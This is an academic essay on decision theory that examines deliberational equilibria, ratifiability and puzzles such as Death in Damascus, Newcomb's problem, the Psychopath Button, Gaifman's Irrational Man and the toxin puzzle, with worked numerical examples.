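Skyrms's main rule for getting to the balance point adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets it out in lecture slides. The agent's *state of indecision* is her list of act credences, p₁, p₂ and so on. She first works out what that state is worth, which Skyrms calls the status quo. It is the value of each act weighted by her credence that she'll do it:

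S = Σ pᵢ × U(Aᵢ)

An act is *covetable* to the extent that it beats the status quo, and an act that doesn't beat it has a covetability of zero:

cov(Aᵢ) = max(U(Aᵢ) − S, 0)

She then moves her credences towards the covetable acts:

new pᵢ = (k × pᵢ + cov(Aᵢ)) / (k + Σ cov(Aⱼ))

The positive number k is an "index of caution". The larger it is, the smaller her steps.

Suppose the man starts out 80 percent confident that he'll go to Aleppo, and k is 1. Aleppo is then worth 0.206 and Damascus 0.794, so the status quo is worth 0.8 × 0.206 + 0.2 × 0.794, or about 0.324. Damascus is worth 0.470 more than that, and Aleppo is worth less. His new credence for Aleppo is 0.8/(1 + 0.470), or about 0.544. He then repeats the calculation with this new credence.

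| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Credence in Aleppo if the journey costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.206 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.457 | 0.543 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.509 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.449 |

The limit is a *deliberational equilibrium*, a set of act credences that further thought about the options gives no reason to change. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if the agent's credences change smoothly from step to step.

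At step 0 Damascus looks almost four times as good as Aleppo, but the man doesn't settle on it yet because, according to Skyrms, he knows another round of calculation could change the comparison. If he loses nothing by thinking further, stopping early would mean turning down information for no reason.

This justifies small steps only while the player has something left to learn. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives an example where a player learns nothing new about her opponent after the first round of calculation. He uses another of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin rule, which multiplies each credence by the value of the act divided by the status quo. The player can comply with a threat or defy it, and after the first round it's settled that her opponent will back down, so defying is plainly better. But under the rule her credence in defying rises only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667,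 0.8, 0.889 and so on.

The choice of rule matters less than it seems, because the resting points don't depend on it. Skyrms requires only that a rule "seeks the good". It may raise the credence of an act only if the act beats the status quo, and it must raise the total credence of the acts that do. Every rule of this kind has the same equilibria. The Darwin rule takes the man from 0.8 to 0.509 and then to 0.5002, so it gets to the same place faster. (It does get stuck at certainty. If his credence in staying is exactly 0, multiplying it by anything leaves it at 0, however good staying looks.)

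The man in the table may never reach equilibrium. With k at 0.2, his credence in Aleppo overshoots, dropping from 0.8 to 0.24, jumping back to 0.74, and eventually swinging between about 0.71 and 0.29 forever. The philosophy blogger wo (2008), who provides an online simulator of the rule in *Deliberation Dynamics*, advises increasing k if no equilibrium appears. This doesn't worry Arntzenius, because he regards the step-by-step story as a dispensable aid. On his view, an ideally rational person's credences would never be wrong, so she would be in equilibrium all along. That makes the theory tidier, but it also means that the path can't help to explain which equilibrium she is in when there are several.

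### A predictor who rewards what it expected

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a Nice Demon who has predicted the agent's act and arranged for her to gain if the prediction was right. If it was, Act 1 pays 1 and Act 2 pays 2. Otherwise, she gets nothing. The agent believes the demon is never wrong, so if her credence that she will do Act 2 is y, she values Act 1 at 1 − y and Act 2 at 2y.

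The two acts have equal value when y is 1/3, so this is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If y rises to 0.34, Act 1 is worth 0.66 and Act 2 is worth 0.68. She then becomes more confident that she'll do Act 2, which raises its value further, until she is certain of it. If y falls to 0.32, Act 1 is worth 0.68 and Act 2 is worth 0.64, and she ends up certain of Act 1. Certainty of either act is stable. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, leaning towards a city makes that city look worse, which moves the man back towards the middle.

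Skyrms's agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that she will do Act 2. Act 1 is then worth 0.9 to her and Act 2 only 0.2, so she ends up doing Act 1 and earns 1, though the demon would have paid 2 to someone who did Act 2. Since the demon is never wrong, an evidential theorist values Act 1 at 1 and Act 2 at 2 throughout, so she does Act 2 and earns 2. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey had hoped to show that evidential and causal reasoning agree once the agent has finished deliberating, but Skyrms used the Nice Demon to show that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation could guarantee this.

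In the matching game with the $4 bonus, the player could write the word that paid more. The Nice Demon's agent cannot choose the prediction in this way, because the demon made it before she began to think. Arntzenius still wants her to get the better result, so he adds to his theory the condition that an ideally rational person is in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. The only equilibrium that meets this condition is the one in which she is certain that she will choose Act 2.

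The condition gives the attractive answer, but it's awkward for a causal theorist to use. The agent has to compare being certain of Act 1, which is worth 1, with being certain of Act 2, which is worth 2, and these are the evidential theorist's figures. Arntzenius can say that an agent who follows the condition will never take only Box 2 in Newcomb's problem, because certainty of taking both boxes is the only equilibrium there. The two theories therefore still disagree about the case that most famously divides them. But this doesn't explain why it is sound to choose between equilibria by comparing how good the news of each would be, when it is unsound to choose between acts that way.

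### Ratifiable acts

An act is *ratifiable* if it is still the best option once the agent supposes that she will do it. Jeffrey introduced the idea in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision* to make evidential decision theory give better answers in cases like Newcomb's problem. Skyrms gives it a precise form. Write U(B | A) for the causal value of act B, worked out with the credences that the agent would have on learning that she was going to do A:

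U(B | A) = Σ P(state | A) × payment(B, state)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Taking only Box 2 is not ratifiable, because even a player who is certain she'll take only that box would get $1,000 more by taking both.

A ratifiable act is much like a self-confirming guess, except that the agent is certain of her act instead of writing down a guess. An act is ratifiable if, given her certainty that she'll do it, it is at least as good as any other. No act is ratifiable in Skyrms's Mean Demon, which resembles Death in Damascus but has unequal losses. The demon, who is never wrong, has arranged for the agent to lose 50 if she does Act 1 and it foresaw Act 1, and 100 if she does Act 2 and it foresaw Act 2. She loses nothing if she does the act it didn't foresee.

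| Problem (first option / second option) | Best if certain of the first | Best if certain of the second | Ratifiable acts | Equilibrium credences in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb (only Box 2 / both boxes) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | 0 |
| Nice Demon (Act 1 / Act 2) | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 1 and Act 2 | 0, 2/3 and 1 |
| Death in Damascus (Aleppo / Damascus) | Damascus | Aleppo | None | 0.5 |
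| Mean Demon (Act 1 / Act 2) | Act 2 | Act 1 | None | 2/3 |

The Nice Demon has the same pattern as the matching game, Newcomb's problem has the same pattern as the game with a $12 bonus, and Death in Damascus and the Mean Demon have the same pattern as the contrary game. But a written guess changes what each button pays, while the certainty of the man in Damascus changes only his belief about what is written in Death's book. Writing one act and doing the other wins the contrary game, but it wouldn't help the man, because Death doesn't consult his note.

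Skyrms also proves that an agent who knows herself well enough must already be certain that she'll do a ratifiable act. The result assumes she knows that she'll gather some information (or just sit and think), update on it, and then do whatever has the highest causal value. It also assumes she knows what she'd do for each thing she might learn. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so she is sure of taking both before she starts. Skyrms remarks that such self-knowledge "flirts with paradox", and an agent facing the Mean Demon can't have all of it, because none of her acts is ratifiable.

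Checking for ratifiability can also reveal when the updating rules lead to a bad equilibrium. Harper's example is a game with two deliberators. The first player can choose A for a guaranteed 0.6, or she can choose L or R, in which case her payoff also depends on the reply of the second player, who can't see which of the two she chose. L gives her 1 if the reply is l and 0 if it is r. R gives her 0.8 if the reply is l and 0.2 if it is r. The second player wants to reply to L with l and to R with r.

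If all the options start with equal credences, L and R are each worth 0.5 to the first player and A is worth 0.6, so her credence in A rises. The credences in L and R fall but stay equal, so the second player has no reason to prefer either reply, and the first player ends up certain of A. Harper thinks rational players would do better. R isn't ratifiable, because the best reply to it leaves the first player with 0.2 when she could have had 0.6. So if she passes up the safe 0.6, the second player should infer that she chose L and reply with l. That gives her 1, so once she sees this, A isn't ratifiable either.

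So a player who follows the rules still has to think about how the other player would interpret her choice, and a theory of deliberation also needs an account of where to start. She has less to work out when the other player is a predictor with a known success rate, but the Nice Demon case shows that the starting point still matters.

### What to do at equilibrium

A credence of 0.5 doesn't determine where the man in Damascus should go, and he still has to be in one city tomorrow. The credence also doesn't come true the way a guess of LEFT does in the matching game, because he will do one thing or the other, and nothing in the equilibrium makes his choice a matter of chance.

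Harper treats the equilibrium credences as the agent's best estimate of what she'd do if she were forced to choose at that moment. Arntzenius takes the more radical view that decision theory evaluates the credences a person has at the end of rational deliberation and doesn't rate acts at all, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". He calls those credences a "mixed decision", a term from game theory that usually means doing each act with a certain probability. He prefers his reading to the usual one because people rarely have a device that would make their choices for them with chosen probabilities, and having one would add new options and so change the problem.

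Joyce answers that at equilibrium the acts the agent might still choose are equally good, so the agent may pick any of them. Once the man has picked Aleppo, he'll be confident that Death is there and wish he had stayed in Damascus. Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision, a rule he names after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". Joyce thinks it can be rational to choose an act one knows one will regret. He seems right in this case, because the man will regret either choice, so the regret gives him no reason to pick one city over the other.

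The claim that either choice is fine is harder to accept when the options are unequal. If travelling lowers the man's payoff by 0.1, both cities are worth 0.45 at equilibrium, so on Joyce's answer he may give up 0.1 to travel to a city where, as soon as he sets out, he'll be almost sure that Death is waiting. An evidential theorist would stay, because the news that the man is going is worth 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 and the news that he is staying is worth 0.01.

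The Mean Demon is a sharper example of the same point. At equilibrium the agent gives Act 1 a credence of 2/3, and each act has an expected loss of 100/3, or about 33. Yet she is certain that the demon foresaw her act, so she is certain to lose either 50 or 100. She may still pick the act that will lose her 100, because the two acts have the same expected loss at equilibrium.

She calculates an expected loss of 33 for each act, though she is sure to lose at least 50. For the causal theorist, the 33 measures how much she would lose by an act given her present uncertainty about what the demon has already set up, and it is not a forecast of her losses. The Newcomb player separates value from news in the same way when preferring both boxes while expecting to find less money in them. This is a consistent way to compare two acts, but a more doubtful way to value her overall state, because the status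 quo S weights each act's causal value by her credence that she'll do it and so leaves out the link between what she does and what the demon foresaw. In Damascus, S comes to 0.5 at equilibrium, although the man is 99 percent sure that he'll die.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's version. If S is the wrong measure of a mixed state, this is a bigger problem for Arntzenius than for Joyce, because Arntzenius evaluates only mixed states, while Joyce needs the equilibrium only to provide the credences with which the agent compares her acts.

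### The Psychopath Button

In 2007, Andy Egan published the best-known objection to causal decision theory in this area. In his example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Since he thinks he is very probably not a psychopath, and pressing the button won't turn him into one, a causal decision theorist seems bound to advise pressing it. Egan thinks pressing it would be irrational.

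Arntzenius gives the case numbers and calls the man Johnny. Pushing the button is worth −100 to Johnny if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't. Not pushing is worth 0. He starts with a credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath, which would rise to 0.9 if he learned that he was going to push and fall to 0 if he learned that he wasn't. On his starting credences, pushing is worth

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

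So he decides to push. But once he is sure he will, pushing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he'd rather not. If he becomes sure he won't push, pushing is worth 10 and he again wants to push, so neither act is ratifiable.

Arntzenius doesn't share Egan's strong intuition against pushing, and can see why a causal theorist might simply push. What bothers him is that Johnny is bound to regret either decision as soon as he has made it. Deliberation removes the regret. If c is Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath, pushing is worth 10 − 110c, which is 0 when c is 1/11. Since c is 0.9 times his credence in pushing, he settles at a credence of 10/99, about 10 percent, that he'll push. (Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but with those figures pushing would still be worth 1 and Johnny would have to keep thinking.)

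Joyce concludes from this that Egan misapplied causal decision theory. The figure of 8.9 comes from credences that Johnny holds before he has treated his own leaning as evidence. If he acts on that figure, he ignores evidence he already has. The blog post *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* discusses a book by Arif Ahmed, a leading critic of causal decision theory. It makes a similar argument and suggests that the main purpose of decision theory is to recommend a state of decision or indecision instead of an act. Armendt's *Causal decision theory and decision instability* (2019) also defends the approach.

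This meets only half of Egan's objection. A causal theorist no longer has to tell Johnny to push, but on Joyce's account Johnny still may, because the two acts tie. If death is worth −1,000 instead of −100, Johnny's equilibrium credence in pushing falls to about 1 percent, but pushing still ties with not pushing. Anyone who thinks pushing would be a serious mistake will find this too lenient. Joyce could reply that they are imagining Johnny already on his way to the button, when pushing is a mistake by causal decision theory too. That may well explain the intuition, but if Johnny chose to push, he would have to go through with it at that same point.

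Other defenders have answered Egan by reconsidering what an agent's options are. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent chooses between intentions rather than acts. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, also holds that decision theory is about decisions, which can affect what the agent believes in ways that the act itself doesn't. He adds that in some cases an agent can bring herself to do the best act only if she updates her beliefs by "imaging". Ordinary updating would have Johnny drop the possibilities in which he doesn't push and rescale the rest, whereas imaging moves the credence of each dropped possibility to the most similar one in which he does push. Johnny has the same mind in both, so imaging leaves his credence that he is a psychopath at 0.01, and he can push without alarm. But imaging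 sets aside the evidence behind Egan's objection, that pushing suggests Johnny is a psychopath, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks he should heed that evidence.

### Dicing with Death

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed gave the man in Damascus a third option. For a small fee, he can toss a coin to decide where he goes, and Death can't predict how it will land. Suppose the journey is free again and the fee is worth 0.05. Tossing the coin gives him an even chance of surviving wherever Death is, so it's worth 0.45 after the fee. Choosing a city himself gives him a 1 percent chance, so most people would pay for the coin toss.

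A causal theorist would never pay to toss the coin. The causal values of the two cities add up to 1 at every credence, so at least one city is always worth 0.5 or more, which beats the coin's 0.45. Further deliberation changed the verdict on the Psychopath Button, but it changes nothing here, because both cities are worth 0.5 at equilibrium. Even if the man starts out certain that he'll toss the coin, and so thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, he does better on the causal theory to keep the fee and just go to one of them. An equilibrium credence of 0.5 looks like a coin toss in the formulas, but only a real coin makes Death worse at finding him.

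Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Death has already committed to one city, so the other is both safe and free. Someone who dies in Aleppo would certainly have lived if he had stayed in Damascus, while the coin would have given him only half a chance. So in hindsight the coin is never the best option. This is true, but it hardly helps the man choose, because he knows that whichever city he picks without the coin will almost certainly be the wrong one.

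When people who reason differently do better, causal theorists usually reply that those people were given more to choose from, which doesn't show that they are more rational. Arntzenius imagines a Newcomb predictor who rewards people for taking only one box even after they have seen what is in both. Taking one box is then foolish, and the people who do it leave richer only because the predictor put more money in front of them. This defence doesn't apply to Ahmed's case, where the people who toss the coin and the people who refuse it face the same choice between one deadly city, one safe city and the coin. "Dicing with Death" therefore seems a more serious problem for this view than the Psychopath Button, where a defender can at least deny that pushing the button is required.

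More recent work replaces Death with the laws of nature. If the world is deterministic, the laws and the past together fix what an agent will do, so they play much the same role as a perfect predictor. Adam Elga's "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" proves that a wide class of decision theories can't require both of two choices that causal theorists tend to accept. One is taking both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's. The other is saying yes when asked whether a deterministic theory is true, if the agent is confident that it is and cares only about speaking the truth. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory by treating the laws as predictors and using the feature that made Death in Damascus unstable, namely that an option's value depends on what the agent expects to decide.

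## The view that these games are circular and have no right answer

On Skyrms's account, the man in Damascus lets his expectations change his reasons and his reasons change his expectations until both settle. Other philosophers think he should never start reasoning this way, and compare it to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Some conclude that a player should ignore any reason that depends on her own choosing and decide on the reasons that are left. Others conclude that there is no right choice.

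### A bonus for being irrational

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, thinks there is still a right choice. In his puzzle of the Irrational Man, Mr. Z shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take either the left-hand box or both. Mr. Z promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Mr. Z is honest and reasons perfectly.

Without the bonus, Adam should obviously take both boxes, so taking one looks like the irrational act that would earn him the extra $100. But if he takes one box because he expects to get $110, he is acting rationally and gets no bonus. The same thing would happen if he then took both boxes as the "irrational" act, so nothing he does in order to earn the bonus will earn it.

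For Gaifman, an act is irrational if the agent believes that an alternative would bring him more. The bonus therefore depends on what Adam believes as he acts, much as the payment did in the brain scanner game. Deliberating until the two options look equally good, as Skyrms's man in Damascus does, doesn't help Adam. Neither option would then be irrational or earn the bonus, so he would again be comparing $20 with $10.

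The paradox can return even if Adam decides that the bonus is out of reach and takes both boxes for the $20. If taking both is the only rational choice, then taking one is irrational and seems to earn the $100 after all. Gaifman compares this to calling the liar sentence neither true nor false. If the sentence is "This sentence is not true", it then seems to be true. He thinks both problems have the same solution. The liar sentence has no truth conditions, so there is nothing to evaluate. Similarly, Mr. Z's offer gives Adam no condition he can use while deliberating, so Adam should ignore the offer and take both boxes.

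An onlooker can still tell whether Adam has met the condition. Adam meets it if he acts on a whim while believing he ought to do something else, and he'll probably be surprised to get the money. Gaifman compares the offer to the sentence "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone except Moore can sensibly assert. Impulsive people will therefore leave with $110 or $120, while Adam leaves with $20. Gaifman accepts this because a rational person can't set out to be irrational for profit.

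In a harmless version of this puzzle, the Rational Man, Mr. Z pays Adam the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and collects $120. But Gaifman argues that the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both. If the second box were hard to open, Adam shouldn't pay someone $11 to crack it, since it holds only $10. Paying would be non-rational, so he would lose the bonus.

That last step is open to doubt. Suppose Adam is convinced that only taking both boxes will count as rational. He then expects $109 if he pays the $11 for the second box and $10 if he leaves it shut, so paying is rational by Gaifman's own definition, and Adam's belief comes true. If he were convinced that only leaving it shut would count, that belief would come true as well. The matching game also had two self-confirming guesses. Similarly, the sentence "This sentence is true" can be called either true or false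 without contradiction. The Rational Man may therefore have more than one consistent way to act, even though he never contradicts himself.

### Cassandra and the loan

Gaifman's next puzzle doesn't depend on a strange bonus. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour. Cassandra tells Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise, and that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

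Lending has a utility of 13 for Eve if Clive pays in full, 7 if he returns only the $1,000, and −16 if she loses the money. Refusing is worth 0. Her own probabilities for the three outcomes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which make lending worth 8.9. Cassandra's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which make it worth −3.3. Eve combines the two sets of probabilities, and because of Cassandra's record she gives hers a weight of 0.8. Lending is then worth

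0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86

So she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra was wrong about her and deserves less weight, say 0.7. Lending is then worth

0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36

So she should lend. But if she lends, she proves Cassandra right and has to give Cassandra more weight, which makes refusing look better again.

The loop arises only if a single wrong prediction would take Cassandra's weight from above 8.9/12.2, or about 0.73, to below it. At that weight, lending and refusing are equally good. If the weight fell only to 0.75, Eve would refuse and have no reason to change her mind. The loop also depends on the numbers in a simpler version, where Eve follows any expert who has been right at least 80 percent of the time in five or more predictions, and if she knows of none, goes by her feelings and lends. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses,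 that becomes seven out of nine, or 78 percent, and Cassandra no longer counts as an expert. If Cassandra had been right 17 times out of 18, one mistake would leave her at 89 percent and there would be no loop.

Gaifman's solution works whatever the numbers are. He thinks Eve can't both use Cassandra's reliability as a reason for her choice and use the choice as evidence of that reliability. Cassandra's mistake will go into her record later, but while Eve is deciding, she should leave the weight at 0.8 and refuse. He treats a prediction that Eve will take the advice the same way, although it would only strengthen her reason for taking it. Joyce would presumably object that once Eve is leaning towards refusing, she already has some evidence against Cassandra, and that Gaifman is telling her to ignore it.

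### The rule against circular reasons

Gaifman draws a general rule from these cases, which he calls the *acyclicity principle*. It applies to statements of the form

I make A true, for reasons R

where A is something the agent can bring about. R may refer to A, but it may not refer to the *choosing* of A, directly or indirectly. Adam can take both boxes because $20 is more than $10. He can't take one box on the grounds that choosing both would be rational and so cost him the bonus, because that reason refers to his choosing.

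The rule has one exception, for *signalling*. Gaifman imagines going to the airport to meet a friend who doesn't need help. He goes so that she'll know he chose to come. His reason refers to his choosing, but only as something another person will believe. The exception is needed because much of social life works this way, including most gestures of friendship and hostility.

A forecast of one's own choice breaks the rule. If Eve thinks it 70 percent likely that she'll lend the money, that is an estimate about her choosing, so it can't be one of her reasons. Levi and Spohn had already barred such estimates, and Gaifman sees their view as a consequence of his rule. Eve could also infer something about what she'll choose from the probability of a past event that is correlated with her choice, even if she judges that the choice has no bearing on the event. To prevent this, Gaifman requires her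 to treat her choice as probabilistically independent of any event she thinks it has no bearing on.

Gaifman thinks a right choice remains because the rule removes reasons but leaves the options unchanged. Adam can still compare $20 with $10, and Eve still has Cassandra's warning about Clive. The rule is less helpful in Death in Damascus. If the man thinks his choice has no bearing on Death's appointment book, he must give Death the same chance of being in Aleppo whether he goes there or stays in Damascus. He can then avoid the city where Death is more likely to be, but only by disregarding that Death is right 99 percent of the time.

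In Newcomb's problem, the rule gives no answer until the player has decided what her choice has a bearing on. If she decides it has no bearing on what is in the closed box, the independence requirement applies and she should take both boxes. Gaifman thinks she can't keep believing this while she watches people who take one box get rich. If the game were played for many thousands of rounds with stakes of $10,000 and $10, he predicts that he and many people he knows would soon take one box. He suspects that even David Lewis, a leading defender of taking both, would join them. Gaifman thinks an agent's view of herself as able to affect the outcome is stronger here than her beliefs about causes. But a causal theorist could accept the acyclicity principle and still take both boxes, because she judges that her choice has no bearing on a box that someone has already filled.

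### Newcomb's problem as a game against oneself

Slezak (1998) argues in *Rational Decision Theory* that Newcomb's problem has no right answer because the player is trying to outguess herself. The predictor bases his prediction on her reasoning, which must in turn take account of his prediction. His prediction only stands in for her own choice, and this hides the circularity. Slezak uses a simpler game to make it clearer. The predictor puts $1 million in whichever of two boxes, X and Y, he expects her not to take. If she decides on X, he has almost certainly foreseen it and put the money in Y. So she should take Y, but he'll have foreseen that too, which gives her a reason to switch back to X, and the reasoning repeats without end.

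This game is circular. It is Death in Damascus with money, and it has the same pattern as the contrary game. Newcomb's problem has a different pattern. A player who expects to take only Box 2 can reason by dominance that she would do better to take both. Once she expects to take both, the same reasoning still favors taking both, so she stops there. To return to taking only Box 2, she has to give up dominance and consider what each act would be evidence for. If she keeps using that method, she keeps reaching the same conclusion, so her reasoning is circular only if she changes methods at every step.

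Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, states the circle more formally. The player chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever she chooses, so she chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses. The first step holds for someone trying to win the game with X and Y, but a player in Newcomb's problem has no general reason to defy the prediction, because doing so can bring the best result or the worst. If the demon expected her to take only Box 2 and she takes both, she gets $1,001,000. If he expected her to take both and she takes only Box 2, she gets nothing.

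Slezak also compares Newcomb's problem to a Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A player whose opponent is her exact duplicate seems to be playing against her own reasoning. Gaifman has a good reply to arguments from duplicates. Identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads equally often over many tosses, but that gives no reason to expect them to match on any one toss. Similarly, a duplicate player doesn't create Newcomb's problem unless there is also evidence that the two players' choices are correlated.

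In 1998 Slezak called the circumstances of Newcomb's choice logically impossible, but in 2005 he described how to set them up in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. Slezak proposes connecting them to a computer that fills the second box, or leaves it empty, in that interval. The person choosing would be in an odd situation but not a contradictory one, whether or not the equipment could tell one choice from the other. The machine would also rely on a brain state from before the moment of decision, which conflicts with an earlier part of the same paper. There he rejects the explanation that the demon succeeds because an earlier brain state leads to both the prediction and the decision, since he thinks only the state at the moment of decision is relevant.

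### Other arguments that there is no right choice

Slezak cites two others with similar views. In 1987 Roy Sorensen traced the trouble to an instability in the player's reasoning, and in 2002 Graham Priest called the problem a rational dilemma, meaning that rationality requires each of two incompatible acts. Priest's claim is stronger than saying that the two standard arguments disagree, because it requires both arguments to be sound. Someone who thinks that only causal effects matter, or that only evidence matters, rejects one of the arguments and so has no dilemma.

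His most surprising ally is Richard Jeffrey, who developed the idea of ratifiability. In 1983 Jeffrey wrote that one may see Newcomb's problem as a rock on which Bayesian decision theory must founder. By 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem, and he compared such problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs all the way round to where it began, in which each flight looks normal but the whole is impossible. The comparison fits the game with X and Y, where a player who follows one method returns to her starting point. It fits Newcomb's problem only if the dominance argument and the argument from expected value are parts of a single method, and this still needs to be shown.

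Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem. If you don't believe that the contents of the closed box depend on a prediction of your choice, you should obviously take both boxes. So in a real Newcomb problem you must believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take. They then ask in which circumstances you will take them. These must be circumstances in which you believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take, so the phrase "how many boxes you will take" appears again and raises the same question. A full description of the problem would therefore be infinitely long, and none of us could understand it.

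Answering "in these circumstances" would stop the regress, but Maitzen and Wilson reject that answer because it doesn't say what the circumstances are. This seems too strict. A waiter might bet a colleague that a customer will order soup, and the customer might overhear. She now believes that the waiter has predicted what she'll order in a situation where she knows about the prediction. She could keep spelling this out forever, but she doesn't have to finish to understand the bet. People often understand something endless through a short rule, as they do with the whole numbers.

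They consider the objection that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a prediction. The player only needs to believe that the million is probably there if she takes one box and probably not there if she takes both. They reply that a conditional probability is a ratio, which is undefined if the player assigns zero probability to taking only one box. A rational player will assign it zero probability unless she already accepts the conditional probabilities, so the regress returns. This reply works only against people who define conditional probability as a ratio, not against those who, like Ramsey, treat it as basic.

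### The toxin puzzle and other jackpots

Under Gaifman's rule, nobody can try to have an intention just for the sake of having it, either. He imagines a device clamped to an agent's head that shows whether she really intends what she is doing, and he thinks it incoherent to ask her to manipulate the device by producing the right intention. The philosopher Gregory Kavka built a well-known puzzle around such a demand. Goldstein and Cave retell it with a player called Harry in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination*.

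A billionaire hands Harry a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She'll give him $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin at four o'clock tomorrow afternoon. He doesn't have to actually drink it. By the afternoon he'll either have the money or not, so drinking would only make him ill. He knows this at midnight, and it seems to prevent him from forming the intention. Harry would do best to intend to drink and then not drink, but he can't plan that, because if he plans not to drink, he no longer intends to drink.

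Goldstein and Cave call this best result the *jackpot*. They think that the toxin puzzle, the surprise examination and Newcomb's problem are all jackpot games with one structure. If A is an attitude, such as intending, and p is what it's directed at, the jackpot is

A(p) and not-p

The player also takes the same attitude to the jackpot as a whole:

A(A(p) and not-p)

From this it follows that she has the attitude to not-p. But to win, she must also have it to p.

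In the surprise examination, a teacher announces that there will be an unexpected exam next week. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they'd be expecting it. With Friday ruled out, they can rule out Thursday in the same way, and so on back to Monday. Goldstein and Cave's Harry enjoys surprises, so the best outcome for him is an exam on Friday that he is justified in not expecting.

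| Game | Attitude Harry needs | What has to happen | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | Intends to drink | He doesn't drink | Intends to drink and intends not to |
| Surprise examination | Doesn't believe there will be an exam on Friday | There is one | Believes it and doesn't believe it |
| Newcomb | Wants to take one box | He takes both | Wants to take one box and wants to take both |

The cases are alike, but their conflicts aren't equally serious. Harry can't sensibly plan both to drink and not to drink. In the examination, he would have to both hold a belief and lack it, which is a contradiction. This also doesn't quite fit the formula, in which he has one attitude to two opposite things. In Newcomb's problem he only has conflicting wants, like a dieter looking at a cake, and people act on one of two conflicting wants every day.

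Aiming for the jackpot also changes the question. Goldstein and Cave agree that a Newcomb player who wants the most money on average should take one box. Their Harry is torn because he wants $1,010,000 (the open box holds $10,000 in their version), and no line of reasoning reliably wins it. The toxin puzzle also changes if Harry settles for less than the jackpot, because he'd gladly accept a day's illness for $1 million. He'd do well if he could intend to drink the toxin and then drink it. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, use a similar idea to argue for taking one box. They hold that a rational person's intentions must cohere over time, and they compare this to a golf swing, which needs follow-through after the club has hit the ball.

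### Does a fallible predictor break the circle?

In the game with X and Y, the player has a reason to switch even though Slezak's predictor is right only 95 percent of the time. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a. If the player is sure she'll take X, she thinks the million is in Y with probability a, so she has a reason to switch whenever a is more than one half. She expects to gain less by switching when the predictor is less accurate.

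The circle can disappear if one box has some other advantage. Suppose she also gets $200,000 for taking Y, whatever is in it. If she is sure she'll take Y, the two boxes are worth

Y: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $200,000

X: a × $1,000,000

X is worth more only if a is above 0.6. With a less accurate predictor, she takes Y and has no reason to change her mind, just as RIGHT became the only self-confirming guess in the game with the $12 bonus. In Newcomb's problem, accuracy affects what an evidential theorist should do, but neither the evidential theorist nor the causal theorist goes in a circle at any accuracy.

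A fallible Mr. Z would make a bigger difference to the Irrational Man, because that paradox needs a judge whom Adam can't deceive. Suppose Mr. Z has secretly decided to reward irrationality and doesn't know that Adam has found out. Adam can take one box, let Mr. Z think he's a fool, and collect $110. Gaifman allows this as a case of signalling, since Adam's reason refers to his choice only as something that Mr. Z will misjudge.

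### Does tossing a coin?

Gaifman says that someone who tosses a coin to decide has made her choice by tossing it. Acting on the result only carries out that choice, and anyone who forecasts the result is forecasting the coin rather than her choice. He also describes a lottery for people who have no coin, in which they think of two different numbers between 1 and 100, divide one by the other, add the first two decimal digits of the answer, and say yes if the total is divisible by 3. A yes then has about one chance in three, provided the predictor can't foresee the numbers.

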